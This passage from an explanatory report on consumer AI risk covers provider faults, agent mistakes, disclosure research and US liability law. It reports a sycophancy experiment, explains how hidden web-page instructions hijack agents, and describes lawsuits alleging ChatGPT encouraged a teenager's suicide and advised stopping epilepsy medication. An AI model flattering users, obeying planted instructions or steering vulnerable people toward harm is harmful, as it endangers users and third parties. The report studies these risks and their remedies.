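In a similar case, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code on 26 March 2026 that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the software clear it at every later turn too. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The company took over a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

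Anthropic explained all of these Claude Code problems on 23 April, seven weeks after it lowered the default effort. In the meantime, users had assumed the problem was their own, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). The company thanked the people who had sent reports and reset every subscriber's usage limits, which gave users more access to the tool but did not make up for the hours they had spent on bad code.

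### A different server or a different model

The remaining fault from 2025 was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed work made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of its own services until 16 September.

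About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because people send so many. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. But the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

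A provider can also switch models on purpose. OpenAI's dots ran on its GPT-6 Astra model when they launched in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI began sending different tasks to different models that need less computing power. One of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. OpenAI measures this with its own test, LifeVal, which includes jobs such as ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

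OpenAI discussed the routing publicly, and the newer models may well do the work better. The savings also helped it offer dots on a cheaper plan. But someone who connected her email in September had judged a service that ran on one model. By December, a different model might be processing her messages, and the dot would look the same to her.

The terms of all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied allowed changes to the service without notice, and they didn't distinguish a redesigned screen from a new model. Some providers are stricter. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. This helps people who choose a model by name, but it wouldn't have warned them about any of the faults in 2025 or 2026, because none involved a change to the weights.

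### When the model acts

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often with access to other software. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended its agents, called dots, from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can read a person's email, book travel, negotiate and pay with the person's card, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

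When a chatbot makes a mistake, the user can usually catch it before acting on it. An agent may act before she can check, so she might discover a mistaken purchase only when she sees her bank statement. Mistaken messages can be worse than mistaken purchases, because a shop may accept a return, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. Messages also affect people who never agreed to the risk. For example, OpenAI suggests that a dot could help rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event. If it got the day wrong, a dozen people might turn up to a locked hall.

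Agents also read text written by strangers, some of whom may be hostile. A model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as tokens, and it can treat words on the page as instructions. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages or files, often to make the system leak private information. Researchers call this prompt injection. Someone who asks an agent to compare hotels won't see everything on the pages it reads, so she can't easily spot such an attack.

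In June 2026, OpenAI added an optional setting to ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode. It turns off live browsing, agent mode and a research feature (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). ChatGPT then relies on saved copies of web pages, so its search results may be limited or out of date (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI launches Lockdown Mode to block prompt injection attacks*). The setting could suit a lawyer with confidential files, but it is a poor choice for somebody who wants help with shopping, because it switches off the features she would use.

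OpenAI also lets users supervise their dots. Users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do without asking, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). They can write custom rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts. According to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval, though dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

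Approval works well for a single purchase, because the user can see the price and the shop. It is less useful when the problem lies in the steps that led to the purchase. A user who approves a $40 hotel deposit may not know that hidden text on a web page steered the agent to that hotel. She could inspect every step, but then the agent would save her little time. If she approves a whole class of actions in advance, she may not see the one that goes wrong.

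### Whether users accept the risk at this stage

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each person stays in control of their agent and decides how much access it gets. On this view, users accept the risks of deployment, even if they had no say in the training data or the tokenizer, because they choose the task, grant the permissions and decide whether to check the result.

Users can accept some of the risks from deployment. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $100 a week on groceries without asking her. She knows roughly what could go wrong and the most she could lose in a week, and she could have set a lower limit or done the shopping herself. If the agent orders far more of something than she needs, she can reasonably be expected to pay for it.

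Now suppose the garlic arrived because the provider had accidentally restored an old instruction the night before, much as xAI did. Her limit still capped the loss. But when she let the agent spend her money, she accepted the risk of its ordinary mistakes, not of a faulty update she had no way of seeing, whatever the size of the limit.

A service's past reliability also influences whether users check its answers, so that choice is less free than it seems. A user who has checked 100 answers and found them all correct will sensibly check fewer. If the provider then changes the model or its instructions, her experience may no longer be a good guide. People who already trusted ChatGPT could have had this problem when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. A general warning about mistakes, such as the one in OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use*, doesn't help her know when to be more careful.

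Permissions raise a similar problem because they can outlast the model a user granted them to. A householder who gives her cleaner a key accepts some risk with that cleaner, and she would expect the agency to tell her if it sent someone else with the same key. She could agree in advance to any cleaner the agency has vetted, and users can likewise agree to a changing product. Many would probably prefer to, because updates also fix faults and hardly anyone wants to approve each one.

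But an agreement like that relies on the provider's vetting. It can cover a replacement the provider has tested with reasonable care, but not one that careful testing would have shown to be much worse at the user's tasks. For a major change, the provider could also have the agent ask the user again before using her bank card or email account. This would take her a few seconds and give her a real chance to refuse.

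In the medicines case, the subscriber chose to ask a chatbot when she could have rung a pharmacist, so some of the risk was hers to accept. But she could not have told from the answer whether a faulty server had handled her question, or whether the provider had just switched her to a model that was weaker in Burmese.

### The five questions for deployment

Users can mostly accept the risks that they set themselves, such as an agent's access to a bank card. Providers explain what an agent can do, and ordinary users can understand that it might buy the wrong thing. They can leave the card unconnected and still use the rest of the service, or require approval for each purchase. Some mistakes will remain even if the provider takes due care, and users can fairly bear the cost of those. The risk from hidden instructions in web pages is harder to accept, because users can't see the instructions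 and may have to give up live browsing to avoid them.

Disclosure is much weaker for the risks that providers set. Anthropic's explanations were unusually detailed, but they came weeks after people had relied on the answers. Most users could understand a short, timely notice that a service was giving worse answers than usual. Pandit and colleagues point out that none of the six services they studied lets consumers direct a change or control when it happens. A user who notices a fault can report it and switch to another service. Such reports helped Anthropic find its faults in both years, though they helped later users more than the people who sent them.

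Some of the risk that depends on the provider remains even when the provider is careful. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful, for example, got past several reviews and tests, and a careful company could have missed it. But ordinary controls should prevent an employee from changing a live chatbot's instructions without review.

A user who understood an agent's permissions and could have refused them has accepted the ordinary mistakes it makes within them, but not faults in instructions, servers or routing that nobody told her about. If such a fault remained despite the provider's care and the provider disclosed it promptly, it may still be fair for her to bear a small loss, but because of that care rather than because she clicked "I agree".

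## Whether disclosure can inform users

If users haven't accepted a risk because nobody told them about it, the natural remedy is to tell them. To protect the subscriber who asked about her two medicines, the provider would have to publish what it knew about its model's Burmese medical answers. She would then have to see that information before she took the pills, understand it, and act on it. Few warnings succeed at every step. If half of a provider's users saw a warning, half of those understood it, and half of those acted on it, the warning would protect one user in eight.

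### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their leading models. In its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including the sources of the training data, its mix of languages, and the instructions companies give to data workers. The average score was about 40.

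| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and the models' effects. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size.

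The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025, and the four companies they scored for the first time all finished in the bottom half. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

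Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed far more. Stanford CRFM found that the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on upstream matters such as data, labour and computing. One likely reason is that a bank, unlike a subscriber paying $20 a month, can refuse to sign a contract until its lawyers have answers. If so, the information goes mainly to customers who were already best able to protect themselves.

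The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), this requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the EU published a template for the summaries. Anthropic has published such a summary for Claude Opus 5.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines some of the first responses. OpenAI wrote that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data and that users can opt out of having their data included. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini, and acknowledged that it might be training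 on copyrighted material and consumer information. The paper concludes that none of the statements is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to help anyone press for changes in how companies train their models.

More detailed lists might not help ordinary users much either. A European Parliament report calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that neither this proposal nor the others it discusses would require measuring how much a work influenced a model's outputs. A novelist could use such a list to check whether her book was used in training, but the café owner who asked for a paragraph about sourdough still couldn't tell whether two of its sentences came from someone else's work.

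Companies also have some good reasons for keeping details of their data private. Competitors could copy their methods, and a full description of the filters would help anyone trying to plant false text in the data. These reasons apply much less to error rates, because a provider could publish how often its model gets medical questions wrong in Burmese without identifying any source.

### Whether the information reaches users

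Hardly anyone opens the terms of service, so a warning is more likely to reach users if it appears beside the answer. Developers haven't included such warnings consistently. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models added disclaimers to medical answers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays.

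Other researchers have found many more warnings. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 99% of answers contained either a disclaimer or advice to seek care. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on questions about low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in all 25 of its answers to written questions and in none of its five answers about images.

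Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. "See a doctor if the pain gets worse" is sensible advice, but it isn't a warning that the answer itself may be wrong. The studies also used different questions and models, so they don't establish how often users now see a warning, though they suggest that the frequency depends heavily on the model and the kind of question. Someone used to seeing disclaimers on written answers might reasonably take their absence from an answer about an X-ray as a sign that the answer was more certain.

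Placement also affects whether a disclosure informs users. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, include guidance on when to seek expert advice or verify the information. But *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory's article in the *Guardian*, reported that the company was playing down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

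### What users understand

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the full data they released. The survey asked what an AI system does when someone gives it a prompt, and 45% of people chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the best description, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer.

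Regular use didn't seem to help people understand how chatbots work. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so the database answer is less mistaken than it was for earlier ones, but the model still writes the reply itself. A person who imagines a database may expect a correct entry or no entry, and might take "the model can make mistakes" to mean that a few entries are out of date.

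The survey also found that 51% of people knew what it means for an AI system to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it meant that the system creates images in its mind. This question is partly a test of vocabulary. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, and 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, though many said this happened rarely. Most users therefore know from experience that chatbots make mistakes, even if they don't know the word for it.

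Users need to know when a model is likely to fail, but they largely don't need to know how it works, just as drivers don't need to understand an engine. Experience is a poor guide to when a model is likely to fail because users can learn only from the mistakes they notice. In the same survey, 95.4% of users were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether a chatbot's answer was accurate.

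One way to tell users when a model may fail is to show how confident it is in each answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about possible designs and found that they interpreted confidence scores differently. Some thought the score was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during their interview. The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but a score could do harm if some users take it as a reason not to check.

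### Whether warnings change what people do

Warren and colleagues then tested confidence scores, labels and sources on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

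People were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw some indication of confidence gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of five and incorrect ones 3.62. They also gave answers marked as high confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so even low-confidence answers seemed more accurate than not. The marking therefore affected their judgement about as much as the truth did, and neither had much effect.

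This result may not hold for people asking their own questions, since the participants were looking at somebody else's and might have been more careful about a drug they were going to take. The researchers also assigned the confidence marks without regard to whether the answers were correct, so the experiment shows how people respond to the marks but not how much accurate marks would help them.

A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing the chatbot's effect on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them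 even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each labelled group differed from the unlabelled one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings normally vary.

| Measure | "AI" label only | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
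| How objective it seemed | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Even the largest of these effects, a difference of 0.18, is small. About 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than one who didn't, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The effects in the last two rows were too small to distinguish from chance. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, because the true effect of either warning on people's belief that they were right could be as large as about 0.2.

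Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the labels didn't change that feeling. People may also believe that a warning applies to everyone except themselves. The researchers ask whether labels about factual mistakes have similar limits, but they didn't test any. Bills in California and New York have proposed warnings for AI companions, but a banner saying only that the chatbot is AI had no measurable effect in this experiment.

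Showing people where an answer is uncertain can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relationships that an answer described made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

### The case for better notices

Some notices do help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered once, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice.

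On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time on their own and 46.1% of the time after the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either their own answer or the advice was right. The 16-percentage-point gap came from following incorrect advice or ignoring correct advice.

A warning that makes people distrust all of a model's advice won't help them tell good advice from bad. Suppose people follow 80% of good advice and 50% of bad advice, and a warning cuts these figures to 64% and 40%. They now follow less bad advice, but they also reject more good advice. Bo and colleagues therefore divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. In this invented example, the ratio is 1.6 both before and after the warning, so people have become more suspicious but no better at judging the advice.

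A plain reminder to verify the advice and adapt it to the problem significantly raised this ratio on the logic questions. More elaborate methods, such as highlighting uncertain words in red, didn't. No method improved the ratio for the jars. This may be because a person can reread a logic question and test the argument, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. If so, a reminder to check works best for people who have a way of checking. The subscriber couldn't test the answer about her medicines by thinking harder, but she could have rung a pharmacist, so a useful warning would include that advice.

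Sources give users another way to check answers. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the claim little support. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues also said she probably wouldn't click on a source when she was in a rush.

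The strongest argument for notices is that they could be more specific. Users soon stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer, and Bo and colleagues mention the option of showing a warning only where error rates are particularly high. A provider could tell the subscriber, in Burmese, that it hadn't tested its model on questions about combining medicines in her language, and that she should ask a pharmacist before taking both. None of these experiments tested a warning that specific, so their disappointing results for general warnings don't show that it would fail.

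Newman and Sawicki are sceptical of the related idea of making users' consent more meaningful by testing whether they understand the terms or by offering them a menu of options. They cite research finding that disclosure rules often fail to help the people they are supposed to protect, and sometimes harm them. In a study by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, disclosing unenforceable terms made people more likely to believe that those terms were enforceable. Better consent procedures could also encourage more companies to use harsh terms by giving them a reliable way to make those terms binding. Newman and Sawicki would prefer to make the worst terms void.

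This is a strong argument against using better notices to move losses onto users, but a weaker one against notices that help people avoid harm. Passing a quiz on the liability cap would not have made the subscriber less likely to take the pills, but a warning about Burmese medical answers might have kept her out of hospital. A provider can give that warning without treating it as a waiver.

### Labels, audits and expert readers

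Other kinds of disclosure don't require users to understand much. Someone buying a fridge can compare two energy labels without knowing how a laboratory measures electricity use. A label for a chatbot could show how many medical questions out of 100 it got wrong in English and in Burmese, or state that nobody had tested the chatbot in Burmese. A subscriber could read the label in a few seconds and compare it with a competitor's.

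A label like this is only as reliable as the test behind it, and a company that runs its own test has an interest in the result. A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data, so even an honest company could publish a misleading label. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

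An independent auditor could check for that overlap and look for causes. With access to the training data, an auditor could count the Burmese pages about medicines, see how many the filters had removed, and compare this with the model's mistakes. According to Stanford HAI, IBM was the only one of the 13 companies that gave outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data. Some developers let outsiders test a model before its release, which can show how often it fails but not necessarily why. An auditor appointed by the developer may also hesitate to publish bad results for fear of losing future work.

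A system card is a developer's technical report on how it tested a model and what it found. Few subscribers will read one, but researchers, journalists and officials do, and they can notice what is missing. When Google was late publishing its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Expert readers still depend on what the developer chooses to include, and Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them.

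Experts who read a company's disclosures protect users only if their findings reach users or make the company behave better. The Index offers some evidence on the second possibility. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, mostly because the researchers had asked them for reports. But the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Publicity can evidently get companies to disclose more, but they are free to stop cooperating.

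### What each remedy could change

These remedies affect different parts of the test for whether a user has accepted a risk.

| Remedy | Questions it could help with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summaries | Disclosure | A list of sources doesn't show where answers are unreliable |
| Specific warnings beside answers | Disclosure, understanding, control | People may discount them or stop noticing them |
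| Links to sources | Control | Checking takes time, and weak sources can look convincing |
| Short labels with error rates | Disclosure, understanding, choice | Somebody has to verify the figures |
| Independent audits | Disclosure, residual risk | Few developers give auditors enough access |
| System cards | Disclosure, mainly to experts | Developers decide what to include |

A label improves users' choices only if they have a better alternative. If every chatbot did badly in Burmese, comparing labels wouldn't help the subscriber find a good one, although it might persuade her to ring a pharmacist instead. Labels also can't list faults the provider hasn't found. Anthropic couldn't have warned Claude's users about the faulty token selection in August 2025 before its engineers knew about it.

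An audit can help show whether a risk is residual by establishing what the developer did and what a careful developer would have done. But neither an audit nor a warning can make a risk residual if it came from carelessness. Suppose a provider discovers that a filter has wrongly removed most of its Burmese medical texts, and it adds an accurate notice in Burmese instead of repairing the filter. Users who read the notice are safer than before, but the provider has left each user to avoid a problem it could have fixed once for everyone, and some users will miss the notice.

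## Who bears the loss in law

If the subscriber sued over her two nights in hospital, the provider would probably argue that she had accepted its terms by clicking "I agree". The result would depend on where she lived, what kind of claim she made, and whether the court regarded a chatbot as a product.

### What a court asks about the agreement

An American court would generally have four things to settle:

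1. Did the user and the provider make a contract?
2. Does the clause cover this kind of harm?
3. Is the clause enforceable?
4. Is this a claim that a contract can waive?

The provider needs the answer to each of these questions to be yes. The existence of a contract is usually the easiest to show, because under *ProCD* and *Specht* the terms bind anyone who had fair notice of them and did something that counted as agreeing. However, American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, so the terms may not bind a user who clicked to agree at 15.

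Courts tend to read a clause narrowly when it excuses a company's own negligence, and many expect the clause to state this clearly. Anthropic's terms mention negligence, but OpenAI's don't. A judge could decide that a user who accepted the "sole risk" of using outputs had accepted the risk of wrong answers, but not the risk that the developer trained the model carelessly.

A court can also refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair to the person who agreed to it, or against public policy, meaning that enforcing such clauses would harm the public. A company generally can't use its terms to escape liability for fraud or, in many states, for gross negligence, which is extreme carelessness. And the subscriber can't waive a claim that belongs to her father.

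Even if the clause is unenforceable, the subscriber still has to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this made her ill.

### Accepting a risk in writing or by conduct

Assumption of risk is the legal defence that an injured person had agreed beforehand to take the risk. The agreement is express if she gave it in words, usually by signing something, and implied if a court infers it from what she did. For example, a footballer who has signed nothing still accepts the risk of colliding with another player, because nobody can play the game without it.

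Courts have also found implied acceptance when someone knew of a danger that another person had carelessly created and went ahead anyway, such as a tenant who keeps using a staircase she knows is broken. Most American states no longer let this defeat her claim completely. They compare the two sides' fault instead, so a tenant found 30% responsible for a $10,000 loss would usually recover $7,000.

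Implied acceptance of a risk normally requires knowledge of the particular danger. A chatbot provider could argue that everyone knows these systems make mistakes, but the subscriber didn't know that the model was unreliable on medicines in Burmese. A court would be more likely to reduce her compensation because she hadn't rung a pharmacist than to find that she had accepted the risk.

Written waivers have protected businesses better. Gina Stelluti suffered long-term injuries in her first spinning class because the instructor hadn't secured her handlebars. She had signed a release, and the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld it, so she received nothing. Hila Keren explains in a review for Jotwell that the court would have set the release aside only for gross negligence.

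The law professor Zahra Takhshid thinks courts would probably once have decided that case differently. She argues in *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability* (2021) that courts used to ask whether such waivers were against public policy, as the California court did with the hospital release in *Tunkl*. Many now ask whether the waiver is unconscionable, so they look more at how the customer came to sign and less at whether businesses of that kind should be free to excuse themselves from liability for their own carelessness.

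The change matters because unconscionability is hard to prove. Zipursky and Takhshid, in *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense*, explain that the doctrine traditionally requires a bargain so unjust that it shocks the conscience. Stelluti's bargain didn't meet that standard, because she was an adult who could have exercised somewhere else. But if every gym can enforce the same release, gyms have less reason to check their handlebars, and a judge who looks only at one customer's bargain will miss that effect.

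Zipursky and Takhshid draw the same lesson from *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had to pay $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free. Their contract sent disputes to arbitration and barred them from bringing claims together with other customers. California's courts regarded such terms as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule. Zipursky and Takhshid disagree with the result but accept part of Justice Scalia's reasoning. In their view, California was really making policy about small claims and powerful companies, and lawyers who present policy arguments as unconscionability will keep losing. Chatbot users could face a similar problem if they wanted to contest a few dollars of hidden token charges, since hardly anyone would bring that claim alone.

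Takhshid proposes letting people bear an activity's inherent risks but voiding any clause that frees a business from liability for negligently injuring them. She notes that many other countries already treat bodily safety as something people can't sign away.

One objection is that adults should be free to accept more risk for a lower price, and that legislatures are better placed than judges to make policy for a whole industry. This is somewhat persuasive when the customer loses an afternoon or a spreadsheet, but much less so when she is physically injured, because she can't see how careful the business has been and a discount doesn't help her protect herself. Takhshid's distinction is also close to the one medicine draws between residual risk and carelessness, so a court that adopted it would let the subscriber accept the risk of ordinary mistakes without excusing the provider for a preventable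 gap in its data.

### When the injury comes from a product

American courts are stricter about disclaimers when a defective product injures someone. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the buyer's wife was injured when the steering of a nearly new car failed. The purchase form limited the manufacturer's duty to replacing faulty parts. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit, partly because the main car makers all used the same warranty, so buyers could not bargain for different terms.

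The rule no longer depends on unfair bargaining. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, disclaimers and waivers generally don't bar claims for injuries to people from defective new products. The maker can inspect the design and spread the cost of accidents across its customers, which an ordinary buyer can't do. The victim may also be a passenger or passer-by who signed nothing. Sellers have more freedom to limit their liability for purely financial losses.

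Much therefore depends on whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother claimed that design choices in the Character.AI app were responsible for her son's death. The company argued that its chatbot was a service (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). A federal judge in Florida disagreed and let product claims go ahead, but only for defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

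*Garcia* was an early ruling, and the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so it didn't establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. Courts in other states don't have to follow it. A California state court had already held that social media platforms weren't products, although it let negligence claims against them continue.

The line between an app and its ideas would be a problem for the subscriber, because a sentence harmed her. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. The court suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might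 be similar to the charts.

The provider would compare the system's answer to the mushroom book. The subscriber would have a stronger case complaining about how the system worked, for instance that it had no check for drug interactions and had never passed a test in Burmese. Both descriptions are accurate, so a court would have to decide which one mattered.

### How the defence has worked so far

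The best-known case involving a chatbot's terms of use is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a filing that November. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company blamed the death, to the extent that anything had caused it, on Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI said its rules required parental permission for someone his age and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also cited the clause under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is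 to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News article reposted by 1001rss.

OpenAI separately disputed causation, saying that Raine had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company could make that argument even if it had no terms of use.

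The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He accused the company of rushing GPT-4o to market without full testing and of changing its Model Spec to require the model to engage in discussions of self-harm, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. These are also allegations, but Edelson identifies a real weakness in the misuse argument, because American product law generally expects makers to allow for misuse they can foresee. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that OpenAI had foreseen that some people might. Raine's age also makes a defence based on a contract more difficult.

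No court ruled on those arguments in the orders that followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). *Raine* appears in the coordination order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, and by 1 December the number of coordinated suits had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

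Two other suits show how much can depend on who is suing. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit brought for his estate concerns his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit while the state suit went on (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI can argue that Soelberg accepted its terms, but his agreement could hardly waive a claim over his mother's death.

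OpenAI has also been sued over medical advice. Bowen Wan's parents sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams a day to nothing before she died. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). In another suit, a pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

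OpenAI's clause about professional advice will presumably come up in such cases. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described the clause as a shift in liability but said nobody knew whether it would be enough.

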